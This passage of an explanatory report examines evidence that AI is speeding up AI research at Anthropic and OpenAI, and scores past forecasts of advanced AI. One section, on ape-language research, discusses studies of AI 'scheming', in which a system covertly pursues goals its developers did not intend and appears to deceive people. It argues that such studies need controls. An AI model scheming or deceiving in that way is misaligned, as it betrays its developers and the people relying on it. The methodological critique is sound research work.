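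Kwa takes the second possibility seriously. Developers in METR's trial who did tasks both with and without access to AI wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines with it. Correcting for wordiness at the middle of that range lowers Kwa's estimate to about 2. People also write things they would previously have skipped, such as a program that draws a diagram of a project's tasks. Kwa settles on about 2.5, and notes that others at METR disagree. This figure covers only researchers' labour. After allowing for the computing power that research also needs, Kwa estimates that 2.8 times the labour gives about 1.8 times the overall pace.

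Staff surveys have produced larger estimates on weaker evidence. In March 2026 the median respondent at Anthropic reported getting four times as much done with AI. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, asked what the survey question was and how long people had spent answering it. METR (2026) found similar faults in a survey that Anthropic used for its February 2026 risk report. It criticised the small sample, the coarse answer options and the framing, and noted that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative response.

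Anthropic's newer automation index relies on work records instead of impressions. *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), published by the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July 2026 and sorted them into categories. Claude then studied how staff did each kind of work, and a separate Claude model graded AI's part in it, from none to fully autonomous. By this measure, Claude "led" about 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February.

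A rise that steep is unlikely to be all grading error, but two versions of Claude may miss the same errors. Outsiders could check for this by grading a random sample of the tasks without seeing Claude's grades. As Narayanan pointed out, automating work also does not guarantee faster progress.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR has made the most thorough attempt so far to measure the pace of a whole research programme. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff studied Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz,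 2026) quotes METR's longer list of evidence, which includes Anthropic's forecasts for a future model and its own analyses of how much AI speeds up its work.

METR did not ask to try the unreleased models, but it saw their test scores. These scores matter because a company may use a model internally for months before releasing it, or never release it. METR could place an unreleased model on the timeline by the day most employees got access to it. Mowshowitz notes that adding the newest internal models raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to about 1.9.

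That estimate uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score devised by the research group Epoch AI. It combines results from many benchmarks, so that researchers can compare models that took different tests. METR compared how fast the scores rose before and after October 2025, and then varied the analysis:

| Analysis | Pace since October 2025, relative to the earlier pace |
|---|---|
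| Anthropic's models, main analysis | 1.9 times (95 per cent interval: 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Alternative analyses, including other assumptions about the spread of task difficulty | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement, using unpublished evidence as well | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

The 95 per cent interval makes the result look more certain than it is. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that the interval covers errors in the models' scores but not the choice of which models to include. The range in the second row is wider because the index, like chess ratings, has no natural unit, so an assumption that stretches the top of the scale makes recent progress look faster. Brinsa reports that most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well. The published benchmark scores are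 therefore compatible with almost no acceleration, and METR's confidence in a larger figure depends partly on evidence that readers cannot see.

METR suggested that the figure for all developers might be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. Only the first explanation would weaken the case for a doubling at Anthropic.

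METR's conclusion applies only to "well-specified tasks", which have a clear goal and a result that someone can grade. The METR team was not unanimous even about those. Anthropic's models also now score close to the maximum on many of the benchmarks, which can therefore record little further improvement. Two weeks later, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a METR study of publicly available models, that the relevant capabilities were also getting harder to measure. As AI improves, its effect on research may therefore become harder to estimate.

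### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

The cause of a doubled pace cannot be determined from the pace alone. Epoch AI found that the best scores on its index also began rising almost twice as fast in April 2024. It linked the change to reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, and to laboratories' greater use of reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward. Evidently, a new training method can produce a speedup as large as the one METR measured.

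METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as an alternative explanation for the acceleration. It thought causes other than AI had probably mattered a good deal in late 2025, but its subjective estimate was that by October 2026 AI accounted for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. One Anthropic researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest factor, and the staff had no agreed view.

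The significance of the 80 per cent figure depends on how much research has accelerated. If the pace has doubled and AI caused 80 per cent of the increase, the pace without AI would have been 1.2 times the old one, so AI made research about 1.7 times as fast. If the pace rose to only 1.3 times the old one, which METR would not have found surprising, the same share means AI made research only about 1.2 times as fast.

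Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from METR's doubling to the effect on researchers. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the unpublished evidence. The calculation goes like this:

1. Capability depends on training compute as well as better algorithms. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms must improve two to three times as fast to double overall progress.
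2. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, labour has to speed up by the square of that figure, or four to nine times.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so after several months the necessary figure might be about ten.

Cotra notes that Anthropic's staff gave a similar answer in informal emoji polls, saying on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster. METR called these polls very loose evidence, and its 2025 trial gives good reason to agree. In Kwa's model, doubling the pace of research takes only about 3.5 times the labour. Both researchers used similar equations, so the gap between 3.5 and 10 comes from untested assumptions.

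Cotra also argues that the acceleration could compound, as in Good's argument. METR's main analysis cannot test this because it compares only two periods, which is enough to show that progress sped up but not that it was still speeding up at the end. Evidence of feedback would require at least a third period, in which the pace rose again as AI took over more of the work.

Epoch AI has already run a test of this kind. In a separate analysis, it fitted several curves to past scores, including a straight line and a hyperbola, and checked how well each predicted data left out of the fitting. Three of the four measures showed acceleration, again apparently because of reasoning models. Inside Anthropic, METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, although researchers described "signs of life". So far, the evidence that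 AI speeds up research is much better than the evidence that this speed-up leads to further speed-ups.

### OpenAI's figures for October 2026

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (18 November 2026) covers spending on AI, research activity and results, but its most quoted figures concern single tasks. Staff gave the company's agents research tasks that would have taken a person two to four hours. The agents completed an estimated 46 per cent of these unaided in October, up from 23 per cent in March.

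An agent that finished only after a person stepped in does not count towards the 46 per cent. This rule is sensible because help is common on longer work. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* reports earlier OpenAI data in which more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. The length of each task is an estimate of how long a person would have taken, and somebody has to decide whether the work is good enough to count as finished. To check the result, an outsider would need the criteria for that decision and a sample of tasks that a second judge had graded independently.

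The figures also depend on which tasks researchers delegate. Agents succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25 per cent of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users. Suppose the success rates stayed fixed at 80 per cent for monitoring and 20 per cent for coding. If monitoring grew from 5 to 43 per cent of delegated tasks, the overall success rate would double from 23 to 46 per cent even though no agent had improved. The real agents almost certainly improved between March and October, but measuring by how much would require separate success rates for each kind of task in both months.

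A success rate also doesn't show how much faster the laboratory works. The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, and *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) puts the heaviest use at $23,000 a day. Some of the extra output may reflect extra spending on computing. OpenAI had run into this problem before. According to eWeek, experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August and rose along with the use of OpenAI's coding agent, but researchers also had much more computing power by then.

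### What ape-language research got wrong

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield et al., 2025) describes how a research community can mislead itself by relying on striking examples. It compares research on AI "scheming", in which a system covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend, with attempts in the 1970s to teach apes human language.

In the most famous anecdote from those years, a chimpanzee named Washoe reportedly saw a swan and signed "water" and "bird". She might have coined a new word or named the water and then the bird. One observation is not enough to tell which, especially if the trainers wrote down the impressive combinations and forgot the meaningless ones. The psychologist Herbert Terrace later studied films of another chimpanzee, Nim, and found that many of Nim's signs repeated what a trainer had just signed.

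Summerfield and colleagues argue that research on scheming has too often relied on anecdotes, lacked control conditions and described machines in human terms without a clear theory. A control condition keeps everything the same except the suspected cause. A control in an ape study might use a trainer who does not know the right answer and so cannot give it away. If an AI system appears to deceive people, researchers might repeat the task without the instruction that seems to invite deception.

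The same caution applies to stories about faster research. One Anthropic researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they tried far more. This is plausible and suggests something to measure, but people may have been skipping those experiments because they were the least promising. A controlled test would take two similar teams with equal computing power, give the new model to one of them, and have judges rate the results without knowing which team had it. It would also reveal failures that nobody thinks to mention in an interview.

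### Replication and conflicts of interest

METR could not rerun Anthropic's year without AI, but other teams could repeat its analysis. OpenAI tracks its own version of the Epoch index, so an outside group could settle on one method in advance and apply it at both companies. If both showed a similar change of pace, an oddity in Anthropic's scores would be less likely to explain the change.

METR has fewer conflicts of interest than the companies do. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that donations fund METR and that it accepts no payment for its evaluations, though companies give it access and free use of their models. During the assessment, one team member received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR also acknowledged that criticising a company's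 redactions could affect its access. Anthropic had some control over the scope as well, and midway through it dropped a planned check of how it divided computing power between safety and making models more capable.

METR nevertheless criticised its host, Anthropic. It agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's own early warning threshold.

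Anthropic had a reason to report a high figure, because it was preparing to sell shares to the public and investors might welcome rapid progress. It also had a reason to report a figure just below two, because its safety policy sets a threshold at a doubling of the pace of progress that is plausibly due to AI. According to Cotra, Anthropic stated in a securities filing in early November that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, though Cotra reads METR's assessment as a sign that it already had. Readers therefore cannot correct Anthropic's figures by guessing the direction of its bias. They have the same difficulty with OpenAI, which measured its own agents and sells them.

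### The case for and against withholding the data

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could describe the kinds of evidence, such as estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks, but could not publish the evidence itself.

Anthropic said the redactions removed information "that could accelerate other AI developers". According to Brinsa, its co-founder Sam McCandlish conceded that they made the work harder to check, but he also argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other laboratories go faster. Anyone who thinks AI is advancing dangerously quickly has reason to take that risk seriously, since publishing a working method for faster progress would add to the danger METR was trying to measure. A company that had to publish everything might also refuse to let evaluators in, and an outside judgement based on secret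 evidence is more useful than none.

The most important question is whether a speed-up can reinforce itself, which depends largely on bottlenecks. Mowshowitz writes in his summary of the assessment that METR saw no bottlenecks or strong diminishing returns that would stop the acceleration, but he also notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. Readers therefore have to take the finding on trust.

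Protecting trade secrets does not explain every difference between what Anthropic knew and what it published. In August it told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version of the same report gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in it. Publishing this information would probably not have helped a competitor build a better model.

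Other fields check confidential data without publishing it. National statistical offices let approved researchers analyse tax records in secure rooms, and staff inspect the results before they leave. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* sets out a plan that could work similarly, giving evaluators from several organisations access comparable to that of the company's own risk assessment teams. If two of those organisations analysed the same records separately and published their estimates before discussing them with each other, readers would no longer depend on one team's judgement. Anthropic could also agree to release the redacted evidence after a fixed delay, since details of how it trained its 2026 models will be much less useful to competitors once those models are out of date.

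## The record of forecasts about advanced AI

Outsiders can judge a forecaster without seeing any company's private records. They only need to check a dated prediction against what happened. People have been predicting human-level AI since the 1950s, so there is already a record to examine.

### Armstrong and Sotala's database

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We’re Predicting AI—or Failing To*, worked from 257 predictions that researchers at the Singularity Institute had collected. Of these, 95 gave a date for AI of roughly human ability. Armstrong reduced each date to a single year, taking the midpoint when a forecaster gave a range.

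The predicted dates often differed by fifty years or more. About a third of the predictions labelled "expert" (21 of 62) put human-level AI 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the 33 labelled "non-expert". Fifteen predictions had already failed, and those had clustered in much the same way. A forecast of about twenty years is convenient because the date is close enough to attract interest but far enough away that the forecaster may have retired by then. The clustering is consistent with forecasters choosing dates for this reason, but does not prove that they did.

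Armstrong and Sotala also tested the "Maes-Garreau law", which holds that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death. Only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death. That is some evidence against the idea that hope of immortality determines the dates.

The most striking conclusion of Armstrong and Sotala (2012) was that experts' predictions looked just like everyone else's. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) repeated it. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, then traced it to a misread spreadsheet. The column thought to identify experts recorded how each person had arrived at a date, and "expert authority" meant roughly that the prediction relied on expert intuition without further reasons. Kurzweil, Good and three others appeared in both the supposed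 expert and non-expert groups. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that they had made a mistake.

Armstrong then sorted the predictions again by the forecaster's occupation. Among researchers working on artificial general intelligence, 54 per cent of predictions fell 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 27 per cent among other AI researchers. The groups are small, so these figures are rough, but they suggest that people who choose to work on general intelligence are more optimistic about it. Anyone citing expert forecasts therefore has to specify which experts made them. Grace could find the error only because Armstrong and Sotala had published their data.

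The wide disagreement and the clustering remain after the correction. The correction also doesn't affect Armstrong and Sotala's explanation for poor forecasts, which they took from research on expert judgement. Experts do well when they repeat similar tasks and soon learn whether they were right, as weather forecasters do. Someone predicting human-level AI gets no such feedback unless they also predict intermediate steps.

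### Grading Kurzweil

Kurzweil deserves credit for making intermediate predictions. His 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* describes life in 2009 in some detail. In *How My Predictions Are Faring*, Kurzweil (2010) counted 147 predictions for that year and judged 115 entirely correct and another 12 "essentially correct", or 86 per cent in total.

Other graders rated Kurzweil's predictions much lower. For Armstrong's *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013), nine volunteers graded 172 statements from the book on a five-point scale from true to false, with "cannot decide" in the middle. They rated 42 per cent true or weakly true, while a second group of volunteers, recruited through another website, rated 30 per cent that way. The programmer Dan Luu checked a different list of Kurzweil's predictions, from Wikipedia, and found 7 per cent accurate.

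Much of the gap comes from vague wording. Kurzweil predicted that by 2009 computer interfaces that people could talk to would be "ubiquitous", would handle simple business transactions and would often have an animated personality. In Armstrong's *Kurzweil’s predictions* (2012), an earlier trial with ten predictions, Armstrong allowed two extra years and compared this one with Siri, the voice assistant on Apple's phones. The verdict depends on how a grader reads it:

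- If "ubiquitous" means that such programs could be found everywhere, the prediction is weakly true, as Armstrong decided.
- If it means that most people had one, the prediction is false, since most people did not own a phone with Siri.
- If every detail has to be right, it is false on any reading of "ubiquitous", because Siri had no animated face.

Armstrong found five of the ten predictions by Kurzweil true to some extent. A reader who required every part of a prediction to be basically right scored the same ten at 10 to 20 per cent.

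The score also depends on how graders divide the text into predictions. Kurzweil wrote that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel, but that local roads would still be mostly conventional. One of the volunteers marked the first statement false and the second true. Counting the statements as a single prediction gives Kurzweil one failure, while counting them separately gives him one success out of two, even though the success was predicting that most local roads would not change.

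Kurzweil grades his own predictions generously. He defends the prediction that computers would be "commonly embedded in clothing and jewelry" partly by pointing to devices that people carry in their shirt pockets. He has a better case on telephones that translate speech, which became popular as phone applications only months after critics had marked the prediction as a miss. But he also counts predictions as "essentially correct" when he thinks they are only a few years from coming true.

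Volunteers who graded Kurzweil's predictions for 2019 found about half of them plainly false. One reader of the results for 2009 thought that he overestimated changes in hardware and biology but did much better on software. If so, his record supports his forecasts about AI more than his forecasts about nanobots and longer lives.

### Surveys of AI researchers

A single forecaster may be unusually optimistic, so Grace and colleagues at AI Impacts surveyed large numbers of researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. They asked some when unaided machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people, and others when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply. The table shows when the combined forecasts reached a 50 per cent chance of each outcome.

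| Survey | Researchers | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |

The surveys' forecast date for tasks hardly changed in six years, then came forward by 13 years in a single year. ChatGPT was released between the last two surveys. Researchers were right to respond to new evidence, but such a large shift means nobody should have relied heavily on the earlier date.

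The wording of the questions has an even larger effect. An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that could do every task could also do every occupation. The forecast date for occupations should therefore be no later than the date for tasks, but in 2023 it was 69 years later. Perhaps "occupation" made people think of surgeons and teachers, and "task" made them think of something smaller. Grace and colleagues also found that people gave later dates when asked for the probability of reaching the milestone by a given year than when asked for the year by which that probability would reach a given level. These answers are better evidence of researchers' uncertainty than of when AI will reach the milestones.

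The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve predictions, has run a newer survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, since 2025. Every month it surveys more than 300 experts and about sixty "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists, and expected that agreement in 2050 if it happens.

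The median date of 2050 assumes that AGI arrives this century, so "experts expect AGI by 2050" is not an accurate summary. Taking the medians at face value, the chance of arrival by 2050 is half of the 80 per cent chance of arrival this century, or 40 per cent. It reaches 50 per cent later in the 2050s.

The Forecasting Research Institute itself once made a similar mistake. According to the discussion of its *Introducing LEAP*, critics noticed that it had misreported a question asking panellists to predict what the panel would later say. Someone who expects a quarter of the panel to call progress rapid has not given a 25 per cent chance of rapid progress. The institute corrected its report.

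### Tournaments and scores

In a forecasting tournament, people give probabilities for events whose outcomes will soon be known, and the organisers score the forecasts. A common measure is the Brier score, (p − o)², where p is the probability the forecaster gave and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A score of 0 is perfect, 1 is the worst possible, and always answering 50 per cent gives 0.25.

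In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 superforecasters and specialists about threats to humanity and nearer-term questions such as how AI would perform on tests. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 questions settled since. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3 per cent probability and specialists 8.6 per cent, for Brier scores of 0.95 and 0.84 respectively.

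The participants also underestimated progress on three AI benchmarks. Across all four questions, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7 per cent and specialists 24.6 per cent. The four errors are not independent, since anyone who expected slow progress in AI would have made all of them. The same groups expected too much progress on green hydrogen and on capturing carbon dioxide from the air, so they were not simply cautious about technology.

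Across all the settled questions, individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The median forecast was better than most individuals' forecasts but did not beat the trend rule. Accuracy on these short-run questions had almost no correlation with people's views on long-run risks, including human extinction. Accurately forecasting next year's benchmark results is therefore not yet a reason to trust someone's forecasts about superintelligence.

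People who follow AI closely did better over a shorter period. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* scored forecasts that 421 people made around the start of 2025. Half of these people expected machines to surpass human workers at every task by 2030.

| Measure | Median forecast for the end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: machine-learning problems (human experts score 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
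| SWE-bench Verified: repairs to software | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench: cybersecurity contests | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld: simple office work on a computer | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

These enthusiasts forecast benchmark results well on the whole, but even they expected only about half the actual revenue. An outdated starting figure explains part of that error. Those who expected machines to surpass people by 2030 made bolder benchmark forecasts than the rest and were about equally accurate. One year of benchmark results could not show which group was right about the longer run.

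### Betting on a Millennium Prize Problem

Armstrong and Sotala thought that people can predict "grind", or steady work, much better than insight, and gave solving famous mathematical problems as their example of insight. The expert panel later estimated the chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a million-dollar prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the median expert gave a chance of about 20 per cent by 2030 and 60 per cent by 2040. On the forecasting site Metaculus, 17 people answered a stricter question, *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024), and their median forecast was December 2035.

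Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reported that in September 2026 OpenAI's agents proved that the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can "blow up". Howlett (2026), in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?*, described the proof as apparently eligible for the prize, but only through a controversial loophole. The proof relies on an outside force acting on the fluid. In November the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge released a heavily AI-assisted proof that needs no such force.

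Even so, the forecaster Dan Mayland will probably get an excellent score for giving the event a 2 per cent chance by 2027. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, he explains that he chose this figure because the panel's question counts a problem as solved only when the Clay institute says so, and the institute waits at least two years after publication. A proof from September 2026 cannot meet that rule before September 2028, so his Brier score for 2027 should be 0.0004. If the question had required only a correct proof, the same forecast would have scored 0.96.

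Mayland would have answered that question differently, and he gave 40 per cent for 2030, twice the panel's median. If the institute accepts a proof by then, he will score 0.36 and the median expert about 0.63. He read the rules skilfully, but anyone who took his 2 per cent as a measure of what AI could do would have been badly misled.

### "AI 2027" and its revisions

*AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, has received more public attention than any of these surveys. In its scenario, AI outperforms the best human programmers by March 2027, automated research then speeds up, and superintelligence follows by the end of the year. *AI 2027* presents this as one plausible course of events. At publication, Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the project, already put his own median estimate for artificial general intelligence at 2028.

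The group has since revised its dates several times. For most of 2026 its main milestone was the "Automated Coder", the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the dates slightly earlier again and reported a better model and better evidence.

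The largest revision came on 10 November 2026 in the group's "Q3.5 Timelines Update". All its authors now thought that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. Previously, the author with the earliest forecast had given only a 50 per cent chance that it would arrive before 2029. The update also gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

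| When | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AI better than the best programmers | March 2027, in the scenario |
| End of 2025 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 (Kokotajlo's median) |
| Spring 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 (Kokotajlo's median) |
| November 2026 | AI that can replace the best AI researchers | Probably 2027 (all authors) |

The rows are not strictly comparable, because replacing the best researchers is harder than replacing programmers. The change in November was therefore larger than the dates alone suggest.

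The main evidence for the update was an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one laboratory. This is the right kind of evidence, since the scenario depends on such a speed-up, but it may not be strong enough to justify so large a change. Raising the chance of a milestone from 25 to 60 per cent, for example, moves the odds from 1 to 3 up to 3 to 2. That is justified only if the new evidence was 4.5 times as likely in a world where the milestone is coming as in one where it is not. A forecaster who finds METR's assessment of Anthropic, published five days before the update, that persuasive should explain why an ordinary burst of progress would not have produced similar evidence.

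### Honest updating and moving the date

A new date can mean that a forecaster has learned something or is avoiding an admission of error. Scores help to tell the two apart, provided that the old forecasts stay on the record. Suppose Ruth and Sam both give a 70 per cent chance that some milestone will arrive within three years, and it doesn't. Each January they state their current probability for the original deadline:

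| | Ruth | Ruth's Brier score | Sam | Sam's Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 70% | 0.49 | 70% | 0.49 |
| Year 2 | 40% | 0.16 | 70% | 0.49 |
| Year 3 | 10% | 0.01 | 70% | 0.49 |
| Average | | 0.22 | | 0.49 |

When the deadline passes, Ruth and Sam announce the same new date for the milestone, three years later, but Ruth had expected the delay and Sam had not. Ruth did slightly better than someone who always says 50 per cent, while Sam did much worse.

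A forecaster can honestly keep moving a predicted date back. If an event has a 10 per cent chance of happening each year, the date by which it is as likely as not to have happened is always about six and a half years away, and it moves back a year for every year that passes without the event. But twenty years without the event have only a 12 per cent chance of occurring, so a forecaster who sees them should start to doubt the 10 per cent. Kurzweil's forecasts of life expectancy slipped by more than a year per year. As Luu recounts, he wrote in 2001 that within ten years people would be gaining more than a year of life expectancy every year. By 2016 he expected this to happen by 2029, so the date had moved back eighteen years in fifteen.

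The AI Futures Project has moved its dates in both directions, which is a good sign. Forecasters who always revise in the same direction could have anticipated the next revision and made it earlier. But a group that overreacts to each quarter's news would also move its dates back and forth, so the project's forecasts for fixed dates need scoring too. The roboticist Rodney Brooks offers a model for this. On 1 January 2018 he published predictions with dates running to 2050, and *Predictions Scorecard, 2019 January 01* (Brooks, 2019) was the first of his annual reviews of them. Brooks grades himself, however, and the 86 per cent that Kurzweil gave his own predictions is a reason to have someone else do the scoring.

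The first big test of the November forecasts comes at the end of 2027, but a single result will be weak evidence of who forecasts well. If AI does not beat top experts at virtually all tasks by then, a forecast of 65 per cent will score 0.42 and one of 35 per cent will score 0.12. If it does, the scores will be reversed. More forecasts for 2027, on smaller steps such as the share of research that AI completes unaided, would make the test more informative. The forecasters would also have to define a "substantial" slowdown in advance, or they could blame a miss on almost any new regulation.
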